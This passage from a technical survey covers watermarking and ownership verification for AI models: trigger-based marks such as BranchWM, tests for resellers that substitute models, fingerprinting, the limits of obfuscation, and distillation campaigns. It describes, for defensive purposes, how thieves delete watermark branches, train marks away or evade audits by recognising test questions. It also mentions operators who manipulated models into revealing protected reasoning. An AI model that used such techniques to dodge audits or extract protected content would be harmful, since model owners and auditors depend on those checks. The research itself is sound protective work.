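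The owner can also search its own server logs. If it sends an unusual sentence through the suspect product and then finds that sentence in the logs, the product uses A, even if the tag broke or the provider erased the evidence from the answer. The log also shows which account sent the query and what text the provider added. If the sentence never appears, that is better evidence of substitution than a trigger that gets no response, because a text search can still find the sentence inside a template that would break a MAC. But outsiders have to trust that the owner hasn't edited the log, whereas anyone can watch a product answer a trigger. An owner that has promised not to store customers' queries can't use this method.

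### When only some queries reach the model

A provider can mix models to save money while keeping some of A's quality. Let $s$ be the share of queries it sends to A, and $d$ the share of triggers that arrive intact. If each trigger is an independent trial, the chance that at least one of $n$ produces evidence is

$$1 - (1 - sd)^n.$$

With $s = 0.3$, $d = 1$ and ten triggers, this is $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$. If one trigger in five breaks, it falls to 94%.

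| Share of queries sent to A | Chance that ten intact triggers hit A at least once | Triggers needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 90 |
| 10% | 65% | 44 |
| 30% | 97% | 13 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 7 |

One hit is enough to show that a product which denies using A does use it. A hit shows little about a product that advertises A, because a provider that substitutes another model for 70% of queries will also produce hits. In that case the owner has to estimate the share of queries sent to A. If 30% of triggers produce hits, the standard error of that figure is 14 percentage points with ten triggers and 4.6 with a hundred. The hit rate also measures only $sd$, the product of the share of queries sent to A and the fraction of triggers that survive there. A result of 24 hits in 100 is equally consistent with a provider that sends 30% of queries to A and damages 20% of the triggers and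 with one that sends 80% to A and damages 70% of them.

The trials may not be independent either. If the provider assigns each account permanently to one model, ten triggers from the same account count as one trial, and the chance of reaching A is 30% instead of 97%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reseller's routing may also depend on the prompt, the customer's price tier, or how busy the servers are. The owner should therefore spread its triggers over several accounts, times of day and types of question. Concealed triggers are long, so if a provider sends long queries to A and short ones to a cheap model, the triggers would reach A more often than customers' questions do, and the owner would underestimate the fraud.

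### How ordinary software breaks triggers

A provider can break every trigger without knowing that triggers exist. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, one altered character is enough. Chat products routinely add a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and many also wrap the user's words in a template, attach documents from a search, translate questions into English, or cut long messages to save money.

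The owner can avoid some of these failures by choosing which part of the request to tag. A chat request usually reaches the model's service as a list of messages, each labelled as the provider's instructions, the user's words or an earlier answer. The table compares four choices. The last is a short code, made of a random number and its tag, that doesn't depend on the surrounding text.

| Tagged part | System prompt added | User's words put in a template | Old messages dropped | Text translated or reworded |
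|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Latest user message | Works | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 100 characters before the tag | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Self-contained code | Works | Works | Works | May work |

The latest user message is the obvious choice if the service receives it separately. The 100-character version also works with templates, but if the tag is concealed, the detector would have to try every possible starting point. In a query of 2,000 tokens, a 128-bit tag could start in about 1,900 places, and computing that many MACs would take about 26 ms at the speed Zhao and colleagues measured.

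Translation software often copies codes and order numbers unchanged, so a self-contained code is the most likely to survive translation. But it is also the easiest to filter out or replay, so the service should accept each code only once. A provider that cuts off the end of a message can remove a tag placed there, whatever the text, so triggers should be short or carry the tag near the beginning.

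A failed test can also look like a negative result. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the token counts that services report can show that two models belong to the same family. In the second half of the study, 189 of 2,160 calls returned an error and another 157 succeeded but omitted the count. Chen recorded such cases as uninformative rather than as differences, and so could score only six of twelve pairs of models.

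An owner should treat refusals, time-outs and truncated answers the same way. The owner could also write triggers that ask the product to quote the message back. If the quotation is exact but the answer contains no evidence, accidental rewording is a less likely explanation, although the quotation would not reveal text that the provider added around the message.

### Choosing the key after seeing the answers

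A dishonest owner can manufacture statistical evidence by searching for a key that fits. If a random key passes the test by luck with probability $p$, and the owner tries $K$ keys after reading the answers, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

With concealed evidence and four word lists, for example, an unmarked 200-token answer contains 90 or more favoured tokens about once in 1.5 billion cases. Such an answer is convincing evidence if the owner fixed the key before seeing it, but an owner who chose the key afterwards could search through 1.5 billion keys and have a roughly even chance of finding one that fits.

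A matching key can be even easier to find when the answers are image labels. With 20 one-bit answers, about one key in a million matches them all, and most wrong keys fail within the first two or three. At the speed Zhao and colleagues measured for HMAC, the search would take about half a minute.

Choosing the evidence key after the queries are sent works only if it is separate from the trigger key. Each query already contains a 128-bit tag, so if a single key determines both the evidence and the triggers, a key chosen later would also have to reproduce every tag, which is infeasible. Owners should therefore derive both keys from one master key.

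Even with a fixed key, an owner could report results selectively. They could send 10,000 valid triggers to an unrelated classifier with ten classes, get about 1,000 matching labels by chance, and show a court only 20 of those. The owner could also choose the pass mark after seeing the results. The right mark depends on the number of classes. For 50 triggers and a false alarm rate below 1%, Poursiami and colleagues require 7 matches with 26 classes and 16 matches with six.

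A commitment like the one Adi and colleagues use for trained watermarks prevents all of this if it covers enough:

1. Before offering the service, the owner fixes the key, the list of prompts, the ownership message and the pass mark.
2. The owner hashes them together and has a trusted authority date the hash, or posts it on a public ledger.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives the original data to an arbitrator, who recomputes the hash and runs the listed tests.

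The hash reveals nothing useful because the key is random, and the owner should show the key only to the arbitrator. Alternatively, the owner can commit separately to each pair of trigger and expected answer and reveal only the pairs it uses.

A commitment establishes a date but doesn't prove who built the model. A relabelling provider could put its own branch in front of A, publish its own commitment, and produce evidence for its own triggers. An arbitrator can settle this by sending both parties' triggers to both services. The real owner's triggers work both in the provider's product and at A's official address, while the provider's triggers work only in its own product.

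Treating a missing watermark response as evidence of substitution requires more trust in the owner, who controls the detector. The owner could switch it off for one customer's account, then accuse that customer of substituting another model. No commitment prevents this, and even an arbitrator who sends the triggers can't see whether the detector was running. The accused customer would have to show the arbitrator its own records, such as invoices and copies of the requests it sent to A.

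### Tests that compare answers

Other methods need no branch, and some need no help from the owner. The simplest is to ask the product which model it is, but Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, defeated this with a system prompt telling three other models that they were LLaMA. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. The same team set two open models to choose the most probable word at every step, which should remove all randomness, and sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies. None of the services' answers exactly matched those from the team's copies.

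Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole distributions instead. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the suspect service, and as many from a trusted copy of the advertised model. Let $k(x, y)$ be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test calculates

$$\mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)],$$

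where $x$ and $x'$ are trusted answers to a prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are the suspect's answers to it. If answers from the same source agree at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree at only 14, the result is $20 + 20 - 28 = 12$. The tester then checks how often two samples from the trusted model alone would differ that much.

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models whose owners or hosts had compressed them or added an output watermark. It caught about 75% of swaps within the Llama family and every other swap between different models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models, at less than a dollar each, and flagged 11. The test would not flag BranchWM, which leaves ordinary answers unchanged.

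Partial routing weakens this test much more than it weakens a trigger. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed copy of it. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest service. If the compressed copy ran outside the owner's service, a fifth of intact triggers would still go unanswered. This is a hard case for the test, though, because a compressed copy behaves almost like the original, and most fraudulent substitutes would not.

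Testers with more access can get stronger evidence. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that takes one answer per prompt from the suspect service and typically 100 from a local copy, then checks how the service's words rank in the copy's probabilities. This requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for proprietary models. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware that certifies which model is running, but the provider has to agree to install it. In their tests, it reduced throughput by 3% under heavy load and 15% with one request at a time.

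### Favourite numbers and substitution

Miao and colleagues' method, from October 2026, is cheaper and looks particularly useful against substitution. Language models have habits when asked to pick a letter, number or colour at random. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each, compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service, and gets a p-value for each question. It combines them with the formula

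$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\Big[\pi\Big(\frac12 - p_j\Big)\Big], \qquad p = \frac12 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T.$$

If four questions give $p_j = 0.5$ and the fifth gives 0.001, then $T \approx 64$ and the combined p-value is 0.005. So one revealing question is enough, even if two models answer the other four alike.

The researchers tested 16 models in 240 combinations of advertised and actual model. With 250 requests and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct for each of the four advertised models they examined in detail. An audit of those models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. In simulations, the method also identified which known candidate was the substitute, giving an owner positive evidence that a silent trigger can't provide.

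The simulations also covered mixed routing. With a half-and-half mixture and 250 requests, the estimated share was off by about 6 percentage points. With 250 intact triggers, the error would be about 3 percentage points, but only if the owner knew how many had arrived intact.

System prompts can also cause false alarms here. When the researchers kept the same model but changed its settings, even some minor changes caused frequent false alarms. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly or in lowercase. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, including an added persona or a long neutral context. The test is therefore much better suited to checking a reseller that promises to pass requests on unchanged than a chatbot with its own instructions. A provider could also evade the test by recognising the five questions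 and forwarding them to the real model.

### Fingerprints from the owner's own model

Owners can use their access to the weights to find behaviour that already distinguishes their model. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, start with four-option questions and search for extra text for each that makes the owner's model switch to an answer it would otherwise almost never choose. The owner sends the altered questions to the suspect and counts how often it makes the same switch. In tests on four model families, models derived from the owner's model scored higher than unrelated ones in 98.6% of comparisons on average.

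*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TOPF, a method that sends the suspect service ordinary questions about mathematics, logic and code. It calculates how probable each word of the answers is according to the owner's model and three open models, and a trained network predicts which of the four the pattern resembles. At a 3% false alarm rate, TOPF detected between 54% and 100% of derived models, depending on the original. Models remained highly similar to the original under new system prompts, added search results and reworded questions, all of which can break a trigger.

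Yang and colleagues recommend using such results as supporting evidence, not definitive proof. If a test catches 90% of derived models with 3% false alarms, a positive result multiplies the odds that an accusation is true by 30. An owner could use a fingerprint to choose which products to investigate, then test those with triggers.

None of the methods in the table changes the model's weights, but BranchWM requires new code in the service. The error rates come from different models and tasks, so they show what each method can do but can't be used to rank the methods.

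| Test | What the tester needs besides text answers | Queries to the suspect | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchWM, by Zhao and colleagues | Secret key and a branch in the owner's service | About 10 | False evidence very rare if the key was fixed in advance; misses depend on routing and damage |
| Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | 250 | 5% false alarms; median of 23% of altered models missed |
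| Favourite choices, by Miao and colleagues | 5,000 stored answers from the official service | 250 | 5% nominal false alarms; over 99.5% of decisions correct for four models |
| Token counts, by Chen | Counts reported by both services | 90 | 2 of 4 related pairs missed, none of 2 unrelated pairs flagged; 6 of 12 pairs untestable |
| Switched answers, by Wu and colleagues | Weights of the owner's model | One per prompt on a private list | 98.6% of comparisons ranked correctly |
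| TOPF, by Yang and colleagues | Weights of the owner's model and three open ones | 3 to 20 | 3% false alarms; 0% to 46% of derived models missed with 20 queries |

### A watermark learned around a frozen model

An, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *NWaaS*, reach unchanged weights by another route. Their system works with models that produce images, and trains two small networks around the model while keeping the model itself frozen. A key generator $G$ turns the secret key $k$ into an input that looks like noise or an abstract picture. The model $M$ processes it as usual, and a decoder $D$ turns the result into an image $m$ that the owner has chosen, such as a logo:

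$$D\big(M(G(k))\big) \approx m.$$

Training pushes the decoder's output towards the logo for the right key, and away from it for wrong keys and ordinary inputs. Customers' queries go through $M$ alone, so their answers stay the same, as with BranchWM. To test its own service, the owner needs one query and accepts a match if the correlation between the decoded image and the logo exceeds 0.95. To test a suspected copy, it compares the correlations for the right key and a random one, and requires them to differ by more than 0.5. An and colleagues chose that threshold from experience, and no cryptographic argument limits how often an unrelated model might pass. However, a correlation test can in principle tolerate small changes to an image that would make a MAC check fail.

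The learned decoder also makes false claims easier. An and colleagues warn that a carelessly trained decoder memorises the logo and produces it from any input. A dishonest claimant could exploit this by training a decoder to turn images from somebody else's model into the claimant's own logo. The owner's dated commitment must therefore cover both networks as well as the key.

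## Stolen weights and distilled copies

A trigger works only if the suspect product sends its queries to the owner's service, where the branch runs. A thief can take the weights, through a break-in or with an insider's help, and run the model elsewhere. A rival can also distill the model by training its own on the service's answers. Neither copy runs the branch, so both answer a trigger like any other query.

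### Deleting the branch

BranchWM adds its branch to the service and leaves the model unchanged, so the weights contain no trace of the watermark. A thief who has only the weights can run them without the watermark on freely available serving software, and one who has also taken the serving code can look for the step that computes a MAC of each prompt and delete it. Zhao and colleagues accept this and limit their guarantee to black-box settings.

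A thief can delete the branch without changing the model's ordinary answers, because those answers never depended on it. The separation that protects customers therefore also makes the watermark easy to remove.

Ngo and colleagues include in their threat model a thief who gets the model through malware or an insider. They call their watermark "persistent to any classifier modifications", but their proof assumes that the signature verifier stays in place. The thief can delete the verifier and run the classifier alone.

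An auditor who queried that copy would find only chance matches with the secret labels, which are not evidence of ownership. Even a thief who left the verifier in place might escape detection, because the thief's website would have no field for entering the separate signatures.

The persistence proof is more useful to the owner, who can retrain the classifier as often as necessary without marking it again. The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues about persistence under gradient descent also covers further training but not deletion.

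### What theory says about marks that survive inspection

Cryptographers have asked whether any program can carry a mark that a thief cannot remove even after reading all the code. The answer depends on obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code without changing its behaviour. The standard modern form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart, even with both originals at hand.

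Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that this rules out a mark that changes no behaviour at all. Let $P$ be a program and $P'$ a marked version that gives the same output on every input, padded to the same size. The thief obfuscates $P'$ to get $O(P')$. The owner's test $T$ has to reject $O(P)$, which never had a mark. But $T$ is itself a feasible computation, so

$$\Big|\Pr\big[T(O(P')) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[T(O(P)) = 1\big]\Big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

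and $T$ must almost always reject $O(P')$ as well. The thief has removed the mark without ever finding it.

A mark that survives must therefore change the program's output somewhere. BranchWM does so on triggers, and the theorem does not apply to it. In 2016, Cohen and colleagues showed that, for pseudorandom functions, changing the output on a negligible share of inputs can be enough, again assuming that obfuscation exists. Their marked program returns special outputs on hidden inputs. These inputs look like random strings, and obfuscation stops the thief from reading them out of the code. Since the thief can't tell the hidden inputs from ordinary ones, any altered program that still works on a reasonable share of inputs will keep some of the special outputs.

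This result doesn't carry over to language models, for two reasons. First, a language model usually answers a reworded question about as well as the original, so the thief can reword every query to destroy any exact tag. This fails with a pseudorandom function because changing one character of the input gives an unrelated output. Second, the thief can query the stolen model and train a clean replacement on its answers, but nobody can feasibly learn a pseudorandom function from examples of its output.

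### How far obfuscation is from practice

The 2024 backdoor by Kalavasis and colleagues uses obfuscation to hide a branch inside a neural network. Their procedure converts the network into a Boolean circuit (one made of simple logic gates), obfuscates it, and converts the result back into a network. If used as a watermark, such a branch would be copied along with the weights, and a thief could not locate it.

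They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical" and leave a practical version, with obfuscation methods that lack a proof, to later work. Part of the difficulty is the size of the circuit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1,500 gates, and a model with seven billion weights performs about seven billion multiplications per token, so the circuit for a single token would have around $10^{13}$ gates before obfuscation made it larger. The obfuscated model would give customers the same answers far more slowly.

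### Training the mark into the weights

For now, an owner who worries about stolen weights has to train the watermark into them, which changes the model's accuracy by a small, unpredictable amount. A thief who takes the weights also gets the watermark and will try to train it away, often using an approximation of the trigger.

Qiu and colleagues tested three such attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, including ones marked with their own method, SEW. The table gives the percentage of triggers that still produced the secret label after each attack. The plain patch and SEW use the same kind of trigger, a random square of six by six pixels, but only SEW trains the network to ignore patterns that nearly match the trigger.

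| Watermark | After Dehydra | After MOTH | After FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images (the 2018 method) | 14.7 | 76.3 | 97.0 |
| Plain patch | 2.7 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| SEW | 98.7 | 97.7 | 98.3 |

SEW lowered accuracy by 0.37 points on CIFAR-10, 0.53 on CIFAR-100 and 0.33 on Tiny ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning removed the watermark only when they also ruined the network. A thief could instead add noise to every image that users upload, but enough noise to cut the watermark's success rate to 15% also cut the network's accuracy from 92.97% to 62.56%.

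*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) addresses models that run on customers' own devices, where the owner also wants to know whose copy leaked. The method attaches a row of small modules to the model and trains each in two versions, one that reacts to its own secret trigger and one that doesn't, so each module stores one bit of an identification number. To make a copy for a new customer, the owner chooses a version of each module, which takes about 4 milliseconds and no further training. Twenty-eight modules give $2^{28}$ combinations, or about 268 million.

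In tests with ten modules, the owner identified the right customer for all 1,000 copies. The three image classifiers lost 0.27 to 0.45 points of accuracy, while the language model LLaMA-2-7B gained 0.19 points on a general knowledge test. After fine-tuning, the owner could still read more than 99% of the bits.

A thief might delete the modules, as with BranchWM's branch. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues add random numbers to the model's main weights and subtract the same numbers from the modules. Suppose a main weight is 5 and the modules add 0.2. The owner adds 3 to the main weight and subtracts 3 from the modules, which gives 8 and −2.8. The sum is still 5.2, but a thief who deletes the modules is left with 8. In their test, deleting the modules cut ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.28% to 1.00%, the accuracy of random guessing. The defense fails if the thief has the original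 main weights, which are easy to get if the owner started from a public model. BranchWM can't use this defense, because its branch contributes nothing to ordinary answers.

Neither group tested distillation. Qiu and colleagues left it out because they think anyone with enough money to distill a model, which takes many queries and a training run, would rather build one independently. But recent reports describe developers with that much money distilling other developers' language models.

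### Distillation through resold access

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, no more than a busy customer might send. Ngo and colleagues suggest query limits and user authentication as defences against distillation. A limit strict enough to stop these accounts would also affect many honest users, and authentication doesn't keep out people who register under false names.

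In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI make the same accusation against six companies and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They say requests arrive through cloud providers, aggregators that hide the customer's identity, and grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, also describes a network of resellers illegally selling access to American models in China.

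These accusations come from competitors and a rival government, but the accusers agree about the method. The resellers are in the same position as the application provider in the BranchWM scenario. A trigger can expose a reseller that relabels the owner's model, but not a laboratory that buys the model's answers and trains on them.

### Why a distilled copy carries no mark

Suppose a distiller sends $q$ ordinary queries and trains a copy on the answers. Let $C_k$ be the copy it gets from the marked service and $C_0$ the copy it would have got from the same service without the branch, with the same random choices throughout. The two services answer identically until a query contains a valid tag. If none does, the training data are the same, so $C_k$ and $C_0$ are the same model, weight for weight. For any test $T_k$ that the owner might run, even with the key and full access to the copy,

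$$\Big|\Pr\big[T_k(C_k) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[T_k(C_0) = 1\big]\Big| \;\le\; \Pr[\text{a query has a valid tag}] \;\le\; \mathrm{Adv}^{\mathrm{prf}}(B) + \frac{q}{2^t}.$$

This is the same bound that protects ordinary customers, applied to a distiller. With 16 million queries and a 128-bit tag, the last term is about $5 \times 10^{-32}$, so the watermark gives the owner practically no help in recognising the copy. Fingerprint tests, which look for behaviour typical of the owner's model, may still succeed, but they would work just as well without the branch.

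A relabelling provider that trains a copy on its own traffic might have logged a few of the owner's triggers. The copy could memorise the replies to those triggers, but it couldn't learn to recognise new ones, because that would require computing the MAC without the key.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their performance-lossless property "contradicts" any defence against distillation. The conflict would exist even without a MAC, because a distilled copy can inherit a mark only if the model's ordinary answers contain some trace of it, and that trace makes them differ from the unmarked model's answers.

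### Altering a share of the answers

For owners who are more worried about distillation, Zhao and colleagues suggest a compromise they credit to Szyller and colleagues. The service applies the watermark to a random selection of ordinary queries, which somewhat reduces performance.

The loss is easy to calculate for a classifier. Let $a$ be its accuracy, $C$ the number of classes and $r$ the share of answers that the service replaces with a different label chosen at random. Replacing a right answer always makes it wrong, while replacing a wrong answer makes it right one time in $C - 1$. The accuracy lost is

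$$r\left(a - \frac{1-a}{C-1}\right).$$

The table applies this to a ten-class classifier that is right 93% of the time.

| Share of answers altered | Accuracy lost (points) | Chance that a customer with 1,000 queries gets an altered answer | Altered answers among 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 10% | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 63% | 16,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.46 | 99% | 80,000 |
| 1% | 0.92 | Over 99.9% | 160,000 |

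At 0.5%, the loss is similar to that of many trained watermarks. At 0.01%, no benchmark would detect it, but about one in ten customers who each send 1,000 queries would receive a deliberately wrong answer.

To test a suspected copy, the owner resends the queries whose answers were altered and counts how many altered labels come back. An unrelated classifier would return at most about one in nine, or 178 of 1,600. A count of 253 would be six standard deviations higher. To reach it, a copy would have to memorise about 15% of the altered answers. On the queries whose altered answers it had not memorised, an accurate copy would nearly always return the ordinary label, which never matches. A copy may or may not memorise that many, because each altered answer contradicts thousands of correct examples. The service should use a keyed function of the query to decide which answers to alter and how.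 If it made a new random choice each time, the distiller could send each query several times and keep the most common answer.

With text, the service can alter answers without making them wrong by favouring certain words, as BranchWM does in its replies to triggers. In the earlier example with four word lists, the bias raised the share of favoured words from 25% to 71%. If the service marks 1% of its answers and the copy reproduces the average exactly, the copy's share is 25.46%. The owner would need about 320,000 tokens, or 1,600 answers of 200 tokens, to detect that difference at six standard deviations. If the service marks 10% of its answers, the owner would need only 16 answers. The lists would have to follow one fixed key, since the copy cannot learn a pattern that changes with every answer. However, a distiller could look for a fixed pattern in ordinary answers and remove it.

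The three US agencies recommend that the service subtly alter its answers only for suspected distillers. They want to make the data less valuable, but the same alterations could also carry a mark. Suppose the monitoring wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 and the service alters 5% of the answers to flagged accounts. Honest customers would then receive one altered answer in 20,000 on average, but all of these would go to the wrongly flagged accounts, where one answer in 20 would change. Only accurate monitoring would protect those customers. The agencies also warn that the accused companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

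Selective marking also misses distillers who never query the service. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies can buy conversations other people have had with a model, which is harder to stop than a direct attack. If honest users held those conversations, only a mark in everybody's answers would reach the buyer. Marking only the final answers may not be enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated its models into revealing their protected reasoning, the internal working that precedes an answer, so the service would have to mark that text as well.

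Preventing distillers from collecting data may be more effective than marking it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers obtain by around 90 to 99%. A 99% cut would reduce a campaign of 16 million exchanges to 160,000. It would also leave the owner with fewer marked answers to test, only about 16 if the service altered 0.01% of its answers.

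### A watermark built to survive distillation

The 2018 watermark usually fades in a distilled copy because its abstract images have little in common with the photographs a distiller sends to the network. In DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues make triggers out of ordinary photographs. They choose four classes spread widely across the network's task, shrink a picture from each to a quarter of its size, and join the four into one image. The secret label is the class to which an unmarked network assigns the lowest probability for such images. During training, an extra loss term pulls examples with the same label closer together, so the network processes triggers much like real members of the class. The owner then distils a practice copy and keeps the 2,000 triggers that work best on it.

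The table shows the results for copies that learned only from the labels the service returned. The JBDA attack starts from a few real training images and generates variations of them, Knockoff uses public photographs, and DFME uses synthetic images. The marked networks themselves were right 85.59% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 50.72% on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy of the copy | Triggers that worked on the copy, DeepTracer | Triggers that worked on the copy, 2018 method |
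|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, JBDA | 58.0% | 77.1% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Knockoff | 67.0% | 74.7% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DFME | 16.7% | 97.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100, JBDA | 14.1% | 31.5% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Knockoff | 34.2% | 100% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DFME | 5.2% | 75.6% | 3.0% |

Yang and colleagues treat a network as stolen if more than 20% of the triggers work. DeepTracer passed this threshold in all 18 tests, which also included pictures of clothing and copies trained on the service's full probabilities. Some of these successes matter little because the copies were too inaccurate to sell, such as a ten-class classifier that was right 17% of the time. But the watermark also survived in the Knockoff copies, which were the most accurate for both datasets in the table. When the service revealed its probabilities, the Knockoff copy of the CIFAR-10 network reached 75.9% accuracy and 98.75%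 of the triggers worked. Most of this trigger success came from the composite images, since 82% of the triggers worked without either the additional loss term or the selection of triggers.

DeepTracer changed the accuracy of the marked networks by less than one point in these tests, which is consistent with the argument about lossless marks. The copies could learn DeepTracer's mark only because the marked network answers some ordinary queries differently from an unmarked one, but those answers need not be worse on average. A mark can therefore survive distillation if the owner only needs to preserve average accuracy, but not if the owner has promised identical answers. An owner can also use both kinds of mark, with a trained watermark against copying and a branch against resale fraud. The branch would then preserve the answers of the already watermarked model.

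SEW takes the opposite approach to DeepTracer. It separates the trigger from similar inputs, which helps against a thief who has the weights but probably makes the mark less likely to pass to a distilled copy. An owner who expects both kinds of theft may have to choose which one to guard against.

DeepTracer's evidence is also weaker than a MAC's. All of its triggers share one secret label, so a network that happened to put such composites in that class would match many of them at once. The calculations for independently drawn labels therefore don't apply. None of the selected triggers worked on unmarked networks, but the selection step discards any that do, so the rate before selection, 0.07%, is more informative. That rate is still far below the threshold. A larger uncertainty is whether these results for image classifiers would hold for the language models targeted in the campaigns that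 AI companies report, which are thousands of times as large.
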